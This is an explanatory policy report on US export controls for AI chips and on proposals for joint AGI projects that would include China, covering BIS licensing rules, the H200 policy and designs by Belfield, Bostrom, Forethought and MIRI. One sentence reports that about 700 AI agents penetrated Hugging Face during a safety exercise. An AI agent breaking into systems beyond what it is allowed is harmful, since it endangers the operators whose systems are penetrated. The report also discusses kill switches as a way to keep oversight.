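# AI chip export controls and Chinese membership in a joint AGI project

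## The controls, the joint-project idea and why they conflict

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some allied governments apply matching rules to the machines that make such chips. Together, these controls serve to keep China behind in AI computing power. Researchers and policy writers have meanwhile discussed a different approach, in which several governments would fund and oversee one programme to build the most advanced AI together. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some versions of this joint project would include China.

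The two policies conflict because members of a joint project share in its work, and Washington uses the controls to delay that same work in China. How much they conflict depends on China's role. China could pay and vote, send staff, use the project's computers over a network, contribute computers built with its own chips, or receive US chips and chipmaking tools on its own territory. Shipping US chips to China would plainly reverse the controls, but China could sit on a governing board without receiving any chips.

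### Compute and the rules on its export

AI developers call computing power "compute". Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, as the model processes text. This usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One H200, a chip that the US company Nvidia announced in 2023, would take nearly 500 years to do this at realistic efficiency. Ten thousand of them would take about two and a half weeks. Developers need additional chips to test ideas before training and to run the finished model for users. A country with fewer or slower chips can still train large models, but its developers must wait longer, pay more or test fewer ideas. Inventive research makes up for some of the shortfall. In *A Path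 Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, calls Chinese researchers very inventive despite having far less computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, including emailing a chip design abroad. A re-export is a shipment of an item under US control from one foreign country to another. If a Malaysian firm buys a server full of Nvidia chips and sells it on to a customer in Shenzhen, it re-exports the server, and the US rules still apply.

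A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Most American exports don't need one. Whether an exporter has to apply depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on applications, and it can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. It also announces in advance whether it will lean towards approval, lean towards denial, or review applications case by case for a given class of goods.

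To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a measure of how powerful a chip is. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most of an AI chip's work consists of these operations. Manufacturers count each one as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Including it puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale, since a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The H200 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and either way its TPP comes to about 15,800. Where the results differ, BIS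 uses the highest. In October 2023 it set the main threshold at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a good deal for running a finished model, so a chip with a modest TPP but fast memory can still be quite useful.

BIS justified the first of these rules, announced on 7 October 2022, by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

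The Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also said on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and only under licence. President Trump told reporters the same day that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept it getting none. He also acknowledged the drawback of withholding chips, in remarks quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

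How far a joint project conflicts with the controls depends on which of these reasons is the main one. If the purpose is to deny computing power to the Chinese military, a project could partly meet it by keeping its chips and models outside China and excluding anyone with military ties. If the purpose is to stay as far ahead of China as possible, those precautions help much less, because a project that taught Chinese members how to build the best models would shrink the lead even if no chips entered China.

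### The case for Chinese membership, and the case against

Supporters of a joint project often have in mind something like CERN, the European laboratory where many states share the cost and results of particle physics research. They want China in it chiefly because China is the other country that might reach AGI first. American and Chinese developers each have a reason to hurry and cut corners on safety, because they fear the other will win. Sheehan describes how leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it has sacrificed safety for speed. A single shared programme would end the race by leaving no rival to beat, but only if its members also gave up or limited their national programmes.

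Another argument, made by Sheehan, is that the United States and China can learn from each other about AI safety. He writes that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Technical research on the safety of advanced models is more established in the United States. China has several years' experience of regulating AI, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and Sheehan thinks future safety breakthroughs may just as well come from there. He accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it, so he would weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it.

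Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel" rather than building AI together. Each government would reduce risks at home for its own reasons, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods. This is the main rival to the argument from shared safety work, because it offers much of the benefit without shared computers or models. However, it provides no means of enforcement. The third argument for a joint project is that membership could make an agreement binding. Governments that promise to limit AI development need a way to check on each other, and a shared data centre is easier to inspect than a rival's secret one. A member that cheated could also lose its vote and its access to the results. Sheehan thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. If he is right, a joint project might help enforce an agreement only once the politics had changed, and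 the argument leaves open how that would happen.

The first objection is theft. People who work on a project learn how it trains its models, and they take that knowledge home. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are also stored in files that can be copied. Anyone with a copy can run or modify the model, and nobody can get the copy back. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that somebody can in principle find.

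Military use is the objection closest to the reason BIS gave in 2022. A model that plans well for a logistics company can plan for an army, and under its policy of military-civil fusion China expects civilian technology to serve military needs. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries can. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported his remarks in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since September 2026. A joint project could forbid military work on its own computers, but it would have much less control over what members later did with the methods they had learned.

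Americans who believe that the United States is ahead, and that its lead keeps it safe, will see a joint project as giving away an advantage for a promise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel that VOA covered that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes cooperation hard, because Washington has a lead to protect and Beijing has little reason to accept a junior role. The objection weakens if the lead is small or short-lived, and Sheehan writes that the American lead in tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed.

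### Where the two governments stand

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, a much smaller step than a joint project. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, produced no results. Sheehan recounts that after Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men also lead the trade talks, so the same officials discuss AI safety and tariffs. Sheehan warns against letting China use the dialogue to offer safety measures in return for chips.

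Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange was due by November. The White House also announced a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was not clear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

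Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested ways to fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in either country. This had already happened outside any US–China dispute, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. But Triolo thought that for a hotline to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other.

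In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides next to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls and restricted remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

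Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent claimed the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, and VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

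These results came from the leaders, not from the dialogue. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue's next round for 27 November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November column in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Both pieces were published before 27 November, so they can't show whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

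Cui Fan, a professor of trade at a Beijing university, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The American record fits that reading fairly well. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, and the specialists VOA interviewed did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation at all. No government is known to have proposed a joint AGI project with China. Whether the controls would allow one is therefore a hypothetical question about what the United States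 and its allies could permit, and what they would have to change, if they ever decided to include China.

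## What joint-project proposals ask of China and of chip exports

Proposals for joint AI projects differ on how far to involve China, and therefore on the rules for chip exports. One excludes China and keeps the export controls. Another lets Chinese investors buy shares in an American AI company, and a third offers China a junior membership that includes the right to buy advanced chips. A separate proposal would have Washington and Beijing decide together who gets chips, but it aims to stop the development of advanced AI and involves no joint project.

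### Keeping China outside

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a joint AGI project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". He thinks the risk of espionage and stolen models is too high. Governments that distrust each other have worked together on CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, but he doubts that they could do the same with AGI. Those are scientific projects with little military use, and he expects advanced AI to have a great deal.

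He instead proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. The nearest precedent is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and get limited access to the technology. The partnership's computers would be in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them, and the US government would probably make decisions after consulting its partners. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership. After training a model on those chips, the partnership could pass the chips on to licensed companies and public bodies in the participating countries.

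China would stay under the export controls and have no vote in the partnership. Belfield accepts that Beijing might feel threatened, so he suggests that the partnership share some information with its rivals, such as edited results of its risk assessments, and possibly admit inspectors. He also thinks a partnership would find it harder than a single government to hide a large training run, because its members would have to tell each other when the run was starting and how much compute it needed. These arrangements would give Beijing some reassurance.

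The same paper also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would give China at least a theoretical way to get chips. It copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that don't follow International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Under the agreement, countries would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that followed the safety rules of a new International AI Agency. They would phase this in, starting with a registry that gave every advanced chip an identity number and then auditing the owners. Later chips might have hardware that reported their location or shut them down unless they received regular approval. A state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied again.

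Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and American fear of espionage. States outside the agency could not import the chips, so China could get them only by joining an organisation that would probably not admit it. Belfield defends the agreement as softer than the controls in place in 2024, which he describes as cutting off all access to advanced chips. China can now buy the H200 under licence, so that comparison is out of date. Whether the agreement would loosen or tighten today's rules depends on whether its members still counted the H200 as one of the most advanced chips.

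### China as a shareholder

China could also have a financial stake in AGI without joining an intergovernmental body. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more ordinary companies build AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. He considers this close to what already happens, since anyone can invest in several of the large AI developers and their suppliers. Rival powers would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent per country.

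A 20 percent stake in the company could carry less than 20 percent of the votes. In Bostrom's example, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or a thousand votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. China could therefore receive a large part of the profits but have little say unless it accepted the framework. The company would also remain subject to the laws of its home country, presumably the United States, whose regulators could stop it from releasing a dangerous product or insist on vetting its technical staff.

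The company would spread a significant part of its data centres over several countries, as far as security allowed. Bostrom wants this because it would make it harder for Washington to seize the company. If Washington tried, other governments could take the data centres on their own soil. For the same reason, he wants the United States to promise never to force foreign shareholders to sell. Promising this to China would be a real concession, because the US government can currently block foreign investments in sensitive companies or limit the investors' votes and access to information.

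Shareholders would get no right to buy chips. In the version of his proposal with a single leading company, Bostrom suggests that friendly governments might help it stay ahead by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. A Chinese state fund could then own part of a company that owed some of its lead to export controls on Chinese firms. He leaves out this kind of government help in the version with several competing companies.

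Bostrom concedes that shares are certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own AGI programmes. The US government might refuse to let the company sell its best AI abroad, and dividends would not make up for that if China was mainly worried about military weakness. He hopes that a stake in the profits would make rivals a little less hurried. With a stake, they might even step back entirely if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, but the danger would then be their main reason for doing so.

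### China as a junior member

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* comes closer to proposing a full joint project, and it includes a draft treaty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published it in January 2026 as work in progress. Its author expects many of the details to be wrong but wants a design ready in case political opinion suddenly changes.

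The design is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with a small group of allies. Washington began with about 60 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent. The Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. Intelsat is therefore a good precedent for cooperation between the United States and its allies, but a much weaker one for a project that includes Washington's main rival.

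The AGI version would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder either, because the author presumes that Washington would refuse. The draft treaty invites China to become an ordinary member, along with the European Union, "Chinese Taipei" and very large companies.

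Each country's votes would match its share of the project's equity. The United States would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Later members could buy another 23 percent in stages, and the remaining 10 percent would go to countries that kept certain rules, whether or not they joined. Even if China bought all the shares available to later members, it would own about 24 percent of the project, including its portion of the reserved 10 percent. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders would have just over that, at 67 percent, so China could not block a decision on which they all agreed.

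China could be a useful voting partner for Washington. If it joined, the two countries could together hold at least 75 percent of the votes, enough to pass a major decision against the wishes of every other founder. Under the plan as Forethought summarizes it, they could not do this, because a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty omits that requirement, and the allies would presumably want it restored before China joined.

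All of the project's own chips would be on the founders' territory, half of them in the United States, so none would be in China. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and no one could use the weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. China would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. Forethought intends the kill switches and the divided weights mainly as protection against the United States, which might otherwise take over the data centres once they had produced AGI.

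None of this requires sending chips to China, but the draft treaty also lists the "ability to purchase frontier chips (e.g. H100s or better)" as a benefit of membership. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with about the same total processing performance as the H200. This right would change little for Japan or Germany, but it would remove the main US restriction for China. The draft does not mention export licences or any monitoring of where the chips go.

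Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to show that the model was not learning to do AI research by itself. The limit is high enough that 100,000 H200s would need more than nine months to reach it at the efficiency assumed in the earlier example. Without breaking this promise, Chinese developers could use their new chips for smaller training runs, and the Chinese military could use them to run finished models. The draft has no procedure for getting the chips back if China left the project.

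In the same paper, Forethought also suggests that the countries in the supply chain might guarantee to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project. Members would then be largely unable to buy them for their own use. While the first idea would open the Chinese market to American chipmakers, this one would close every national market to these chips, including China's.

Washington might also lose its power to decide the matter alone. Under the draft treaty, turning away a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules counts as a major decision, which the United States could not make by itself with its 52 percent of the votes. If its allies wanted China in, the United States might have to accept China as a member with a right to buy chips.

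Countries that did not join could still be in "good standing" if they had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or taken other aggressive action against members. In return they would get part of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft does not include chips among these benefits. A two-thirds vote would decide which countries had lost their good standing, and those countries would be cut off from all trade related to AI.

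China would thus have to choose whether to join and buy chips, cooperate from outside and use some AI services, or do neither and lose access to both. Forethought hopes to get other suppliers to refuse chips to countries that do neither, and names China and Russia as possible examples. But the same suppliers also have leverage over the United States. Forethought lists a threat by chip-supplying countries to sell to China instead as one of the threats that might push Washington into an international project.

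### A US–China council to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give China a much stronger position. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that fears AI much more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues considered a joint project but rejected it because nobody yet knows how to make such an AI safe, whoever builds it. Their agreement would instead halt development, possibly for decades.

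The proposed agreement still matters for a joint project because it shows what chip controls might look like if China helped run them. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and each country could veto decisions of the technical body that handled daily work. Scher and colleagues also mention a globally monitored AI project as one condition for eventually lifting the halt, so a joint project might inherit some of these arrangements.

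The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre. Countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so cheating with smaller groups would be slow. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

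Exports would then follow rules that somewhat resemble BIS licensing policy, administered by a body answerable to both powers. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, with advance notice and tracking, while sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for chipmaking tools. The whole council would have to consent even to a sale between members, and would consider whether the buyer might divert the tools or leave the agreement. They argue that chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that built chip factories and then left could keep producing chips for many more years.

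This would give China easier access to American chips and give the United States a veto over China's purchases of chipmaking tools. China would get a veto too, because the rule as drafted covers transfers of tools within and between all member countries. If the Netherlands and the United States had both joined, China could stop the Dutch company ASML from supplying a factory in Arizona. The United States, which currently decides such matters with its allies, would be giving a rival a say in the growth of its chip industry.

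Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that neither government is worried enough to accept it. The chip rules also depend on the halt. Letting China buy chips is much easier if nobody may use them to train a more advanced model and foreign inspectors can verify this. If a joint project were still trying to build AGI, the same chips would be more dangerous if a member that had them decided to leave.

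### What each design uses chip denial for

Forethought proposes withholding chips from China mainly to pressure it to join the project. The United States and its allies would therefore have to keep their export controls until China becomes a member, and then lift them at least in part.

In Belfield's agreement, losing access to chips is also a penalty for a country that stops following the rules. This can work only on a country that has been importing chips, so applying it to China would mean relaxing the controls before knowing whether China would comply. Belfield thinks the threat would be effective because advanced chips are hard to stockpile, as new ones overtake them within a few years or even months. That may be true for a developer competing to train the best model, but older chips can still run a finished model.

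Under the MIRI proposal, China would help deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, including by stopping its own manufacturers from selling to them. American export controls have never required this of China, whose chips are the obvious alternative for a country that cannot buy Nvidia's.

All of these uses rely on a small number of suppliers. Belfield counts between one and three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies on the same companies to enforce limits on computing power without a joint project, through security features built into the chips. If Chinese manufacturers caught up, a design that used chips as a reward or a penalty would lose much of its leverage over China, and jointly enforced rules would need China's cooperation even more.

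| Design | China's role | Where the chips sit and who controls them | Exports to members | Exports to others | Use of chip denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: allied partnership | Outsider that receives some information | United States; US government leads | Newest chips go to the project, older ones to licensed bodies | Controls on China continue | Keeps the project ahead |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Probably outside | Importing countries; owners, subject to audits | Allowed while they follow the rules | No large quantities of advanced chips | Pressure to join; penalty for breaking rules |
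| Bostrom: single company | Shareholder, perhaps up to 20% | Several countries; the company, under its home country's law | Shares bring no right to chips | Governments may restrict competitors | Keeps the company ahead |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Member with votes, but not a founder | Half in the US, half in other founding countries; founders have kill switches | Right to buy frontier chips | No right to chips; no AI trade at all without good standing | Pressure to join |
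| Scher and colleagues: halt | Equal of the US on the council | Declared sites in each country; owners, under inspection | Chips normally approved; tools need council consensus | Normally refused | Rule enforced jointly |

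## Which controls each form of Chinese participation would touch

The United States controls several kinds of goods and services under separate rules, and it can relax one set while keeping the others. In January 2026, for example, it made some AI chips easier to sell to China but left its restrictions on chipmaking machines unchanged. The changes a joint project would need therefore depend on what China would do in it, though the proposals for such projects mostly treat export controls as a single thing that governments either keep or lift.

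BIS puts advanced AI chips in class 3A090 and computers that contain them in class 4A090. It also sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 changes.

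### AI chips and the H200 rule

Sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS widened the requirement a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after it learned that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most of these chips, so it expects to refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it.

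The exception is for the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips. BIS replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, but AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This seems to exclude any new chip that a manufacturer designs just under the limits for Chinese customers.

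The applicant then has to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Exports of a given model to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of the processing power that the same model has supplied to users in the United States since it went on sale.
- The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. Nobody on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that face special licence requirements, may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
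- The applicant must describe how the buyer will guard the chips and check its own customers. It must also list any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

The 50 percent limit depends on American demand for the same model. If American customers had received two million H200s, China could receive up to one million. As American customers move to newer chips, the allowance for the H200 will stop growing.

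Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 that goes to China from any other country still faces a presumption of denial. Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collects its 25 percent payment there. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the payment as an import tariff. Charging it on entry avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports. The payment is not in BIS's licensing rule, so the government could drop it without changing the licence conditions.

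A US licence does not guarantee delivery. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing has limited H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them must stay outside the mainland. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it already counted those chips as exported to China.

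On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. It had sold China $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason, and that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell China the next generation, Blackwell. Washington still seems to allow H200 sales, since Bessent said three days later that China could buy the chip under licence.

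### Memory, chipmaking tools and design software

An AI chip sits idle if its memory can't supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the processor. BIS began controlling exports of this memory in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The H200 has high-bandwidth memory built in, so a Chinese buyer gets the memory with the chip. But the H200 policy doesn't cover separate stacks, so a Chinese company that wants them for processors of its own design needs a licence for the memory itself.

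The December 2024 rule also tightened the controls on chipmaking tools, which BIS had introduced in October 2022 and extended in October 2023. It created eight new classes of goods, software and technology and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS said it controlled the tools as well as the chips because a country that can make advanced chips doesn't have to buy them. The controls also cover important parts of the machines. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a licence exception that allows limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions.

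Chipmaking tools also need regular maintenance, and a replacement part may need its own licence. BIS also restricts what "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) may do to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. An American engineer who repaired a machine at an advanced Chinese chip factory would be supporting production there, even if he brought no parts.

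Chip designers need specialised software to place billions of transistors, and some of this software requires a US export licence. Users normally unlock the software with a digital key and receive a new key when they renew their subscription. BIS stated in December 2024 that such a key falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks. A customer in China that already has a controlled program installed can therefore still depend on a US export licence to keep using it.

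### Chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers

Many companies design chips but have no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips. Often another company then packages them into finished components. A designer can evade the controls by ordering a chip that looks too weak to need a licence and having a packaging company build it into a component that exceeds the limits. The foundry may not know, especially if its contract prevents it from examining the design.

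In January 2025 BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Under its foundry rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise (BIS 2025). They can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer after an application, if the designer counts as "authorized" because it meets certain criteria, or if a foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip is too weak to need a licence.

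The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), made this much harder for Chinese designers. Foundries and packagers can no longer rely on those attestations if the designer is in China or has a Chinese parent company, according to National Law Review (2026). Chinese designers can't become authorized either, because authorized designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that are mostly US allies, and must have no Chinese parent. They would instead need BIS to approve them. If a designer is neither authorized nor approved, the foundry needs a licence to ship an advanced chip that counts as a controlled AI chip, whatever the destination.

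Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that TSMC stopped some deliveries because the presumption applied to its 16 and 14 nanometre manufacturing processes, which are about ten years old. Phones, televisions and cars use chips made this way.

If a joint project designed its own chips, these rules would apply to it too. It could apply for approval if it had its headquarters in an allied country and no Chinese parent. In April, BIS (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for applications. A company that applies later can be an authorized designer for only 180 days. A project with headquarters outside the listed country groups would be at a disadvantage even without Chinese ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers, for example, cannot count as authorized.

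### Why buying outside the United States does not avoid the rules

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods that were never in the United States. An item may be covered if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory with essential equipment derived from them. Coverage also depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. Advanced chip factories depend on American technology and tools, so a Taiwanese processor or a Korean memory stack can need a US licence.

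The rule covers AI chip shipments to every country, and the November 2026 changes did not alter that. According to National Law Review, a chip subject to the rule remains so when built into a server. A project in Geneva that bought its computers from a Taiwanese company would therefore have to follow American rules.

Chips made in China may also come under the rule if the factory used American tools and the chips are powerful enough. If China wanted to contribute its own computers, the US government might have to clear the chips legally before the project used them, as well as accept the contribution politically.

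In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to certain chipmaking machines made abroad with American technology, and to machines containing essential components, such as chips, that can't be made without that technology. The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls on chipmaking tools, so a Dutch or Japanese manufacturer might still need a licence from its own government even if the US government gave permission.

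### What five forms of participation would require

China could participate in five ways: funding the project and voting in it, seconding staff to its sites, remotely using the project's computers outside China, contributing Chinese-made compute, and receiving controlled chips or tools in China. In the table, "untouched" means the form of participation does not by itself trigger that control. "Licence" means BIS could approve a particular transaction under its present rules. "Rule change" means BIS would have to change its policy before it could approve such transactions regularly, though it could still make a single exception because a presumption of denial is not an absolute ban.

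| Control | Funding and votes | Seconded staff | Remote compute access | Chinese-made compute | Chips or tools in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Untouched | Untouched if they only work at the site | Licence for large volumes | Licence if US rules reach the chips | Licence for the H200 and similar chips; rule change for better ones |
| High-bandwidth memory | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Licence if Chinese chipmakers import it | Included in a licensed chip; separate licence for loose stacks |
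| Chipmaking tools and servicing | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched for existing chips; licence to expand with controlled tools | Licence; rule change for regular supply to advanced factories |
| Chip-design software | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Licence if a new design needs controlled software | Untouched for a data centre |
| Foundry and packaging rules | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Licence if a foreign foundry makes the chips | Untouched for American-designed chips |
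| Foreign direct product rule | Untouched | Untouched | Extends the chip rules to chips made abroad | May extend them to Chinese-made chips | Extends chip and tool rules to goods made abroad |
| Limits on US persons | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Licence if Americans help develop or make advanced chips in China | Licence if they install or service tools at advanced factories |

The column for seconded staff is almost empty because these controls concern hardware and chip production. But if Chinese staff learned controlled technology at a site in the United States, BIS would treat this as an export to China.

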